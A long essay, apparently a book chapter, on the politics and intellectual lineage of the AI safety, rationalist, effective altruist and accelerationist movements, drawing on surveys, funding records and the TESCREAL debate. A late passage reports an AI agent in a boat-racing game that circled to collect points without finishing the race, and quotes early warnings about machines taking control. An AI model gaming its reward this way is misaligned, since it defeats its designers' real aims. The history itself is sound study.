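Thiel, Andreessen and Yudkowsky are easy to study because they write and speak so much, but they may not be typical of the people who agree with them. If the Extropians passed on their politics along with their ideas about the future, ordinary members of today's movements should be unusually libertarian. We can check this for the rationalists because organisers at LessWrong have surveyed its users on and off since 2009.

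### A libertarian minority

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey when the site was a few months old. *Survey Results* (2009) reports answers from 166 people, 160 of them men. Of the 138 who gave a usable answer about their politics, 62 (45%) were libertarians. By comparison, 11% of Americans in a 2014 Pew survey called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant.

The libertarian share has been lower in every later survey in this table:

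| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| 2024 | 279 | 28% | 36% | 21% |

By 2014 the share had fallen to about a quarter, and it has probably stayed near there except in 2022, when few people took part. *2022 Survey Results* also reports an error that let people write in their own labels, which may have drawn answers away from the standard ones. Even if the 165 people who answered that question had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 27% to 41%.

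None of these samples was random, because anyone who saw a link could take part. In the comments on *2012 survey results*, one user said they knew several people close to the community who had not heard of the survey, including some who used the chat channel or went to meetups but rarely read the site. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which can't be true of LessWrong's readers in general. The surveys therefore describe the more committed users, and we don't know how other users' politics differ.

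The labels also changed. In 2011 Alexander described libertarians as socially permissive and in favour of minimal taxes, like supporters of the US Libertarian Party, and gave Scandinavia as his example of socialism. One libertarian socialist said he had chosen "socialist" because of these examples, and would otherwise have ticked "libertarian". The organisers replaced "socialist" with "social democrat" in 2014 and later offered both. Some of the change therefore reflects the survey's wording, though wording seems unlikely to explain the whole fall from 45% to 25%.

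Few of the libertarians seem to have joined the Libertarian Party. Of the 923 people who answered the question about party registration as Americans in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, 39% were registered Democrats, 8% Republicans and 3% Libertarians, and nearly half had not registered with any party. A libertarian may see little point in joining a party that rarely wins elections, so registration is weak evidence of what the group believes and better evidence of how it would vote.

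Answers to policy questions were similar. In 2014, respondents averaged 3.1 on a scale from 1 (taxes should be lower) to 5 (taxes should be higher), and 3.2 on the minimum wage. These averages don't fit a libertarian movement, although they could hide an evenly divided group.

The 2023 respondents were much more negative about government competence. They gave an average of 2.0 out of 5 when asked whether the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits, and 2.8 when asked whether financial regulation makes markets work well and fairly. They also leaned slightly towards agreeing that profit-seeking companies buy up firms that try to pay more and cut their wages. Many of them seem to doubt that officials know what they are doing, but also don't trust the market to do better.

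A quarter is still about twice the national figure. Alexander has also surveyed the readers of his own blog, usually getting several thousand responses. In one survey, readers who identified with LessWrong were more liberal and more libertarian than the rest, and less conservative and less neoreactionary. So there is a libertarian inheritance, but only among a minority. The neoreactionaries whom Land and Moldbug attracted are much rarer, with three people calling themselves reactionaries in 2024.

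### Newcomers or converts

The libertarian share could have fallen because libertarians changed their minds or because other people joined. The second explanation fits the early years much better. The 2011 survey included 352 libertarians, more than the 2009 survey's 166 respondents in total, so the number of libertarians had grown while their share fell.

*2011 Survey Results* reports that 302 of the 1,090 respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days. If 45% of them were still libertarians, they would account for about 136 of the 352 libertarians in the survey. The remaining 216 would be roughly 27% of the 788 newcomers. An ordinary difference between old and new members could therefore explain the whole decline, even if no one changed their views.

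One commenter analysed 822 of the respondents and found that more committed members were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist, but this depended almost entirely on how long they had been in the community. People who had read more of Yudkowsky's essays, or earned more votes from other users, did not differ significantly in their politics. If the essays made people libertarian, those who had read the most should have been more libertarian than others who joined at the same time.

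The commenter's explanation was that Overcoming Bias was a fairly libertarian blog and so attracted libertarian readers. The commenter added that more people from outside the United States had probably joined since, and that they were more likely to be socialists. This supports a limited claim of descent from libertarianism. Hanson brought an audience that shaped the early membership, but later arrivals did not have to share its politics to stay.

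That first audience did not adopt all of Hanson's views either. In 2009, three quarters of the 114 people who gave an opinion thought the singularity would look more like Yudkowsky's version, which owed less to Hayek, than like Hanson's.

By 2024, fewer than one in twelve respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days. The largest group, 22%, had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. Teenagers who arrived this way had no particular reason to have heard of libertarian thinkers such as Hayek.

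Some conversions surely happened. In a small informal survey of LessWrong users, people who wanted a minimal state or none said they came from both liberal and conservative backgrounds. The survey doesn't show whether they changed their minds before finding the site or because of it. Settling this would require following the same people from year to year, including those who left.

### Effective altruists and accelerationists

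LessWrong users only partly overlap with the AI safety movement. In 2024, only 24% of surveyed users firmly considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and 47% said they were not part of it at all. Many people now enter the field through effective altruism, whose members are considerably less libertarian than LessWrong users.

In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 12% in the centre. Another 7% chose "libertarian", and fewer than 5% were on the right. Compared with earlier years, fewer respondents chose the left and more chose the centre or centre-left.

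The LessWrong figure is nearly four times as high, a gap that is hard to explain by wording alone, though the questions may account for part of it. The effective altruists had to choose either "libertarian" or a position from left to right, so left-leaning libertarians could not report both. LessWrong respondents chose among political philosophies. The effective altruists also decided for themselves whether to take part, and roughly 40% fewer did so than in 2022.

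There are no comparable data on supporters of e/acc, so claims about the politics of ordinary accelerationists rest on what the movement's leaders write. The informal Twitter poll in which its followers split evenly between left and right was open to anyone who saw it, including people who follow the movement because they dislike it. E/acc has no membership list or annual conference through which to distribute a questionnaire, but a researcher could survey people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles, as many did in 2023, and ask them separately about taxes, welfare and the regulation of AI.

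### What technology founders want from government

The nearest substitute is Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's 2017 survey of technology entrepreneurs. They questioned more than 600 founders and chief executives found through a database of start-ups. For comparison, they also surveyed campaign donors, the general public and Stanford students.

The 24% of entrepreneurs who seemed to want a hands-off government had agreed with a statement describing a society in which government provides only national defence and police protection, and leaves people alone to earn whatever they can. The society described is almost exactly Nozick's minimal state.

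The same statement implies abolishing state pensions and public schools, which the 44% of Democrats who agreed with it probably don't want. People often agree with a survey statement because it sounds pleasant, and highly educated people do this less, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far the entrepreneurs are to the left of the public. Still, about three quarters of the entrepreneurs did not endorse the central idea of libertarian politics when asked.

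The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution and disliked unions and regulation. They were also liberal on social questions such as same-sex marriage and gun control, and more supportive of trade and immigration than most Americans.

Broockman and his colleagues found this combination to be rare among other rich Americans. Founders may hold these views out of self-interest, since a regulation can stop a start-up altogether while a tax is due only after the founder has succeeded. But self-interest may not be the full explanation, because among the Stanford students, those in computer science were warier of regulation than those in biology before most of them had companies to protect. The industry may attract people who already hold these views, or people may acquire them while learning to program.

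"Techno-libertarian" is therefore a misleading name for most of these founders, who are content for the state to tax and spend as long as it does not tell companies how to operate. Denmark has had roughly this arrangement for decades, with generous benefits and relatively easy dismissal of workers. Some of the founders might have had to choose "socialist" on Alexander's 2011 form.

The survey also confirms that suspicion of regulation is poor evidence that someone's views come from the Extropians, since it is widespread among founders who cannot have read the Extropian mailing list. Wanting to abolish the state would be stronger evidence, because hardly anyone in the industry wants that.

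Since 2017, some prominent technologists have moved towards the Republicans, including Andreessen, who supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump in 2024. AI has also become a subject of regulation in its own right. Founders who think labour law is too strict might still favour licensing AI systems that could kill people, but nobody asked them about such licences.

### Fieldwork among AI researchers

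The journalist Jasmine Sun has looked for such views inside the AI companies. She told Qureshi in June 2026 that she had been interviewing researchers off the record, for an hour at a time, about AI and the future. Some were libertarians, some were on the left, and others did not care about politics. Almost none knew what career advice to give an average 17-year-old, because they expected AI to take so many jobs.

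Many AI researchers Sun knows in San Francisco are enthusiastic about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. This fits the entrepreneurs' pattern because it would redistribute an enormous amount of money while leaving companies free to automate. Sun also found that "doomer", a term for people who want to slow down or regulate AI, had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She worries that this keeps impressionable young people from choosing safety work. If she is right, engineers may avoid talking about regulation for fear of sounding timid, whatever they think about the state.

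Sun chose her subjects partly from friends and acquaintances, and nobody else can check the conversations because they were off the record. The conversations are good evidence that people inside the companies hold a range of political views, but not of how common each view is.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety movement as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They analysed the movement's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read Bostrom in a university group, get career advice from an organisation in the movement, take a job at an AI company and then follow safety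 research on the movement's forums.

This plausibly describes how the ideas now spread, and it doesn't require anyone to inherit a political philosophy. A newcomer can learn to forecast, bet and worry about superintelligence in a few months without hearing of the Extropians. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, academic economics, where students also learn from a small circle and then apply to it for jobs.

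Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects complaints from people in or near the field. Some established academics long regarded the field as a fringe group looking for recruits. Its members often find peer review too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, says that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Many researchers therefore post their work on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, where their friends and colleagues will read it first. The forum therefore remains important even to people who may have no interest in rationalism.

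The separation also shows in published work. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper. They chose co-authorship over citations because a citation may mean agreement, criticism or mere politeness.

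In the collaboration network, 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Randomly shuffling the labels or rewiring the connections a thousand times did not produce separation this strong. A few people link the camps. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises the within-camp share to 86%, and removing 400 raises it to 91%.

The headline figure makes the gap look more absolute than it is. By Roytburg and Miller's classification, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the work closest to the rationalists appears. Its "safety" side includes researchers who study how to make a model robust to unfamiliar data, which an engineer could work on without any view on human extinction.

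Differences in intellectual origins or in training could explain why the two camps seldom work together. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Participants complained of a shortage of time, money and people to study. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often and placed less value on research with human subjects. These divisions are familiar between engineers and social scientists, and they would probably exist whatever the movements' intellectual origins.

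Most of the 93 participants worked at universities, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, so the sample includes few people from AI companies. Participants had been in the field for 4.4 years on average, so the typical participant joined after 2020, well over a decade after the Extropy Institute closed.

### The money

In 2012 Alexander asked LessWrong users to describe the site in a few words, and one jokingly answered "a sinister instrument of billionaire Peter Thiel". Thiel had been one of the most important early donors to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2006 he offered to match $100,000 in gifts from other donors, and his foundation eventually gave about $1.6 million.

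These gifts fitted Thiel's other interests at the time. Also in 2006, he pledged $3.5 million to Aubrey de Grey's research on ageing, and two years later he helped to start the Seasteading Institute. One donor was thus funding work on longer life, floating cities and safe superintelligence, which is evidence that the Extropians' combination of interests survived in at least one rich man. Thiel also invested early in DeepMind, whose founders had met him through the Singularity Institute's annual summit, so his contact with the safety movement helped to start one of the companies that the movement now worries about.

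Thiel later broke with the movement, as his attack on Bostrom and his lectures on the Antichrist showed. There is little sign that his money changed the institute's views before then. Yudkowsky turned against rushing to build AI in about 2002, several years before Thiel's first large gift, and moved further from Thiel's position afterwards.

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy granted Yudkowsky's institute more than $14 million, about nine times what Thiel's foundation had given. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are major supporters of the Democrats.

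The rest of the field grew faster still:

| Date | Funder | Sum and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | About $1.2 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, for the Future of Life Institute |
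| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | More than $100 million in commitments to various causes, before the FTX exchange went bankrupt |
| From January 2024 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million for work on advanced AI |

Transformer, which reports the last figure, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The figure covers universities and individual researchers as well as nonprofits, so not every recipient belongs to the movement. Buterin's gift is the most closely tied to the libertarian lineage, because the money came from a technology that the cypherpunks had hoped for. The Future of Life Institute later organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

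Accelerationists have needed less philanthropy because investors will directly fund what they want to build. Verdon's company, Extropic, raised about $14 million in 2023. Andreessen's firm has also funded advocacy through Leading the Future, a $100 million campaign group. An investor may back Verdon's chips without sharing his ideas about thermodynamics, and a firm that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to oppose regulation regardless of which ideas have influenced its partners.

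Safety donors have made such investments too. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given heavily to Yudkowsky's institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part. They may have thought that a careful company should be at the frontier. Inferring their beliefs from their funding alone would lead to the contradictory conclusion that they both supported and opposed building powerful AI.

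Funding is better evidence of which ideas could grow. Without grants to pay salaries, few of the people who now work on AI safety would have entered the field. A funder can also change the balance of opinion without persuading anybody. Suppose 100 people apply for grants and 30 of them think AI will probably kill everyone. If a foundation funds 20 of those 30 and five of the others, 80% of its grantees will hold that view, compared with 30% of the applicants.

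A list of grants shows only the 25 successful applicants. To find out whether money shaped belief in AI safety or in e/acc, a historian would also need the rejected applications, the letters between donors and recipients, and a record of what the recipients thought before they applied.

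## Rival readings of the lineage

Scholars and critics read the surviving records in very different ways. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see AI safety and accelerationism as branches of one ideology with roots in eugenics. Mollie Gleiberman sees the concern for safety as a disguise. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier find several rival politics, rather than the single one Gebru and Torres describe. Most of the important ideas may have come from outside these milieus.

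### One bundle

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians think the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about. Cosmists, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's version, expect humans to merge with their technology and spread through the universe. Longtermists treat improving the far future as a key moral priority.

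DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents her 2024 paper with Torres as an answer to the question of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence at all. Their answer depends on a distinction between two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). In the first, governments and experts tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, people hope to do it with genetic engineering and other new technologies. The argument then has five steps:

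1. Early transhumanists were eugenicists. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
2. Modern transhumanism belongs to the second wave.
3. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or alongside it, largely through the same people, who kept its hope for a superior species and its habit of ranking people by intelligence.
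4. People with these beliefs founded, funded or inspired the leading AI companies.
5. The companies are therefore chasing an inherited utopia. They want a system with no defined purpose, which engineers cannot test for safety as they would test a system built for one job.

As Globaia notes in its summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres don't claim that everyone who works on AI holds these beliefs or has even heard of them.

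The fourth step is the best supported. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind and Anthropic also got early money through the safety movement's contacts and donors. This would be hard to explain if the people building AI had no connection to the people worried about it.

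Torres also puts e/acc in the bundle, although the acronym has no letter for it. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, became a transhumanist and is now an "ardent apostate". Torres compares the two camps to a quarrelling family, since both want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, and in this view they differ only about timing. But one camp thinks that building superintelligence now would kill everyone, which makes the disagreement about more than timing.

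The eugenics claim is harder to assess. Nobody disputes that some of the intellectual ancestors were eugenicists. Bell and Taillandier quote Haldane's wish to prevent "the inevitably inefficient one per cent of the population" from being born, though he also attacked eugenicists who used biology to justify inequalities of class and race. But eugenics was respectable among educated people in Britain between the wars. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society, and Ronald Fisher campaigned for eugenics while inventing much of modern statistics. Huxley's membership in the society doesn't make AI safety eugenic, just as Keynes's doesn't make deficit spending eugenic.

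The important question is whether later members kept the eugenicists' attitudes. Bostrom's old email, which made a racist claim about intelligence, is evidence that at least one central figure once held such a view. But the Extropians opposed coercion, and Sandberg defended an equal right to refuse enhancement. Gebru and Torres can reply that free choices may still produce a society that treats disabled people as mistakes. This worry about enhancement is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

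It is also unclear how many people hold the whole bundle. The writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, raised this question with Torres in an interview. If half of all AI researchers accepted each of the seven beliefs, and accepting one made no difference to accepting another, fewer than 1% would accept all seven. A survey that found 10 or 20% would be good evidence of a real bundle, but existing surveys covered other questions. They do show that the share of libertarians is about four times as large on LessWrong as in effective altruism, so even neighbouring movements in the bundle differ in their politics.

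The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the term can be useful because it names assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share and no longer notice, which helps outsiders follow the argument. Brennan objects to grouping Andreessen with the rationalists, because he expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while they think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. The contrast is less clear than Brennan suggests, since Andreessen's manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff". Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile called him a "TESCREAList" for a while. But Andreessen enjoys adopting his critics' labels, and a joke in a profile doesn't show that he believes in all seven ideologies.

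### The bundle in 2026, and two replies

Academics now commonly use the acronym TESCREAL. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, use it to explain why technology billionaires love the socialist novelist Iain M. Banks, whose novels depict a society of plenty run by benevolent machines. They call TESCREAL the latest mutation of the Californian Ideology and compare it to the stem of a Y, with one egalitarian branch and one neoreactionary branch.

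Their account also shows how the label can obscure differences between the movements it covers. They name David Pearce and Nick Bostrom as the key figures of both transhumanism and Extropianism, although the two men founded their association partly to get away from Extropian politics. They describe rationalism as the standpoint of the Enlightenment, directed at reaching or controlling the singularity, and leave out the blogs about bias and betting where the rationalists began.

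*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses the genealogy to explain why it found so little discussion of race in AI safety papers. Language models sorted 69,290 conference papers by topic, and of the 2,182 classed as AI safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva attributes this neglect to the field's "intellectual roots", citing Gebru and Torres. But the method allowed each paper only one category and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics rather than safety, whoever wrote it.

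Another, simpler explanation is that machine learning researchers rarely write about race, whatever their intellectual ancestry. Silva found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55% of them appeared at three small ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among roughly 67,600 papers at the main technical conferences, or about one in 600. Silva has good evidence that safety research neglects race, but would need to compare safety research with technical fields that have no link to the bundle before blaming its roots.

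James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered Gebru and Torres from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They objected that the acronym makes a loose network look like a plot and ignores left-wing futurists. They returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the socialist podcast Bungacast that also discussed what might replace "bourgeois futurism". Haldane and Bernal are good evidence for their side, because both wanted posthumans and the end of capitalism, which shows that wanting posthumans doesn't commit anyone to free markets. But Bernal's writing from 1929 doesn't address Gebru and Torres's main concern, which is who funds AI today.

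The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, defends transhumanism against related charges in books by Adam Becker and Adam Kirsch, but does not mention Gebru, Torres or their acronym. He argues that a new form of life need not replace the old ones, since bacteria still flourish billions of years after more complex cells evolved. Neanderthals, however, died out after modern humans spread. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding strict rules to stop companies from building it. These positions are consistent, since someone who thinks a perpetual-motion machine is impossible can still want to stop a company from draining a river to build one.

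Ćirković's views are more useful as evidence than his arguments are. He edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom and considers existential risk the foundation of all thinking about the future. Yet he dismisses most fear of AI as "doomsterism" and cites Yudkowsky's latest book as an example. If someone so close to the centre of the supposed bundle rejects the safety movement's main claim, the bundle must be fairly loose. His definition of transhumanism is even broader, covering any belief that people can rationally improve the human condition through knowledge, which would include support for vaccination.

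### A new brand or a change of mind

Hughes also appears in Gleiberman's history, this time as a strategist. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She says transhumanists had found by the late 1990s that the Extropians' politics were a liability, so they presented the same goals as humanitarian work. One version promised that new technology would save lives, while another warned that it might end them. She thinks the warning worked better because of "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws early so that critics have less to attack.

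Her main document is a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes told transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make new technologies safe and available to all. She also quotes an appeal from the same year in which the Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. That sounds like effective altruism, several years before the movement existed. Toby Ord is a personal link between transhumanism and effective altruism. He wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 defending cognitive enhancement, three years before he helped launch Giving What We Can.

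This is good evidence of continuity between the groups and of a deliberate change in vocabulary. Gleiberman notes that "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" replaced talk of the singularity, which had come to sound eccentric. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, both as part of this change and because it had sold its old name to Singularity University.

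But Hughes could have recommended an opinion because it was popular and also believed it. He was a social democrat, and two years later he defended public regulation at length in a book. He was not mainly worried about extinction. We can learn from his paper what he wanted transhumanists to say about medicine and equality, but much less about why Yudkowsky stopped trying to build AI as fast as possible.

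To separate strategy from a real change of mind, we need things that a convert would do and a strategist would not:

- **The audience.** A strategist reassures outsiders. Yudkowsky argued about the dangers with people who already longed for the singularity and needed no reassurance.
- **Concealment.** A strategist hides the old goal. Yudkowsky still says openly that he hopes for a posthuman future.
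- **Cost.** A strategist doesn't ask for a measure that would defeat the plan. In 2023, when AI had become respectable and rich, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut it down.

If one strategist in 20 would call for a worldwide ban and one convert in two would, his call for one multiplies the odds that he is sincere by ten. Private letters could still reverse this conclusion. An email from 2002 recommending fear as a way to raise money for the original plan, if one were found, would be nearly decisive evidence that he was insincere.

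Gleiberman's theory fits companies better than it fits Yudkowsky. A firm that warns about AI while selling it may well gain from seeming responsible. Anthropic's six-week delay in training a model does not show whether the company is sincere, because a calculating company could also have accepted that delay. But if optimism about AI is transhumanism and fear of AI is transhumanism in disguise, no statement about AI could count against her theory.

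### A constellation with socialist beginnings

Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism an "ideological constellation" and do not look for a hidden unity in it. They mean that transhumanists borrow existing political traditions and redefine their central ideas, such as freedom, equality and the state. They tell its history through three pairs of thinkers. The first pair is the socialists Haldane and Bernal. The second is Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, who wanted liberal international institutions, and FM-2030, who expected computer networks to make governments obsolete. The third is More and Bostrom.

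Bernal imagined that people would spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, occupied with dancing, poetry and love, before surgeons gave them mechanical senses and limbs. He thought reformed capitalism might bring about scientific planning, but he preferred Soviet planning.

Over the century, the centre of transhumanism moved from Britain to the United States and from socialism to liberalism, and computers joined biology as the favourite technology. Bell and Taillandier find that some beliefs survived. Most transhumanists think that changing human nature will achieve more than reforming institutions, that a scientific or business elite should lead the way, and that humanity as a whole comes before any nation. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* is more critical of the preference for changing human nature over reforming institutions, describing technology as the "up wing" route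 out of political argument altogether.

Taillandier's three kinds of transhumanist future differ in what moves history forward, which helps to explain why people with such similar hopes disagree about what to do. Her article appeared in 2021, before e/acc, so the last column of this table extends it.

| Future | What moves history forward | Earlier example | Closest current position |
|---|---|---|---|
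| Promethean | Individuals who use technology to remake themselves | More's morphological freedom | More's hope that AI will cure ageing |
| Spontaneous | The market, which puts scattered knowledge in order | Miller and Drexler's markets of programs | Andreessen's manifesto |
| Scalar | Reasoning that adds up everyone's interests over the long term | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" | Effective altruists who fund AI safety |

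The table helps explain some old arguments. When More says that a pause would condemn living people to die of old age, he is speaking for individuals who want to go on living. An effective altruist who replies with the number of possible future lives has shifted the argument from those individuals to people who might exist. An accelerationist may reject both arguments on the grounds that nobody should be making such calculations.

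Several people fit Taillandier's reading badly. It describes all three ideas as liberal, but Land kept the market and discarded the individuals it was supposed to serve, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected a machine to move history forward. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, another essay by Taillandier, may suit Yudkowsky's later position better. It distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman, and connects existential risk with the wish to preserve intelligence and civilisation. His wish to halt AI for decades so that civilisation survives is rather conservative in that sense.

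This is the most accurate of the critical histories, but it describes ideas better than it shows how they spread. Engineers in the 1970s named one design for a space colony the Bernal sphere, and Brand was promoting such colonies at the time. The name honours Bernal, but it doesn't show that Gerard O'Neill got the idea of space colonies from him, let alone that Brand's readers absorbed any Marxism. A constellation is also easy to find, since almost any set of thinkers will share some ideas and disagree about others. And a history of transhumanism explains little about the many people now in AI safety who don't want to become posthuman.

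### Roots outside the milieus

The main arguments about controlling machines are older than the Whole Earth Catalog. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast for us to interrupt it, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. He mentioned W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described an intelligence explosion in which a machine smarter than any person designs even better machines. He called the first machine of this kind the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

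The idea that a technology might kill everyone came with the atomic bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would destroy humanity's whole future. Bostrom's argument about existential risk is similar, and does not depend on Extropian ideas.

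The bomb also influenced Brand. Fred Turner told Sun in 2025 that "We are as gods" made sense to people who had only recently learned that humanity could destroy the Earth. So the nuclear age may have shaped both the Catalog and AI safety, which would explain some of the resemblance between them even if AI safety did not descend directly from the Catalog.

Researchers in machine learning could also discover the problem for themselves. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, began to warn publicly about extinction, after decades of working in laboratories rather than debating on mailing lists.

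All this explains the arguments much better than it explains the movement. Good's paper was 35 years old when the Singularity Institute opened, and hardly anyone had made a career of the problem it described. Vinge cited Good, Yudkowsky read Vinge, and the mailing lists then supplied people who would work on the problem full-time. The later scientific route isn't wholly separate from this online community, since some of the researchers who brought safety into machine learning had been reading LessWrong for years.

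The most obvious source of accelerationism outside the counterculture and libertarianism is commercial interest. People who sell AI or invest in it want to build more of it and dislike rules that slow them down. Car makers fought safety rules in the 1960s for similar reasons, without drawing on Hayek. Commercial interest explains most of the lobbying but not much of the philosophy. Land had no AI company to protect when he wrote "Meltdown", and a firm that wanted lower costs would have little reason to appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. Commercial interest can also lead to different political positions, since Anthropic and Andreessen's firm both profit from AI but gave money to opposing campaigns.

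Turner suggested a different kind of explanation to Sun, which is that people tend to see themselves as being like the new machines of their time. In the late nineteenth century they began to think of their bodies as motors that needed fuel and maintenance, and went to the gymnasium. Now they think of themselves as information. Sun recognised this from her conversations with believers in general AI, who ask whether the body isn't just an information system that a machine could copy.

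On this view, accelerationism is an attitude that returns with each new technology. The Italian Futurists had it about cars and aeroplanes, so the view doesn't require a chain of acquaintances from Marinetti to Verdon. But fear returns just as regularly. Turner's pattern can explain why someone would greet AI with rapture, but not why one engineer joins e/acc while a colleague wants an AI treaty.

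Turner's essay "The Texan Ideology" shifts his focus from machines to places. In a passage quoted by The Baffler, which published the essay, he argues that the networks of the 1990s turned social life into a resource for "the oldest form of capitalism, extraction", and that Texas suits this kind of business. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces part of the ending, where he says the ideology is returning to California. His example is a February 2025 essay in the *Stanford Review*, "Manifest Destiny is the Antidote to Bureaucracy". If he is right, the politics of today's technology leaders may owe more to oil and land than to communes. But Thiel co-founded the *Stanford Review* as a student in the 1980s, so at least some of what Turner calls Texan was present in California before *Wired* began publishing.

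### When an origin matters

Even if one of these histories is entirely correct, it might give us no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

How people arrived at a belief matters when we have no other evidence for it. If 20 people put the chance of extinction at 90% without offering an argument, and they took the number from one another, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. The same is true of 20 investors who put the chance at zero. Learning that an estimate spread this way removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

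In other cases, the origin matters only in deciding whether to trust the people involved. If a company says its model is safe but refuses to publish the tests, we have to consider what it stands to gain, and Gleiberman's history becomes relevant. If Gebru and Torres are right that eugenic attitudes persist among the people who build AI, those people should not decide alone whose wishes a superintelligence will serve, even if everything they have written about controlling it is correct.

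Once somebody has set out an argument in full, its origin usually doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The founders of e/acc rely on Ronald Fisher's theorem about variation and fitness. The theorem follows from its assumptions regardless of what Fisher thought about sterilisation, and we can see where the founders misapply it without knowing who he was.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Gebru and Torres's genealogical method against them, tracing their talk of millenarian cults to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. That account may be right, but it is no better a refutation than their history of eugenics. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) takes a more useful approach. It reconstructs three objections, including the claim that people would have chances to intervene before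 a catastrophe, and judges each on its merits.

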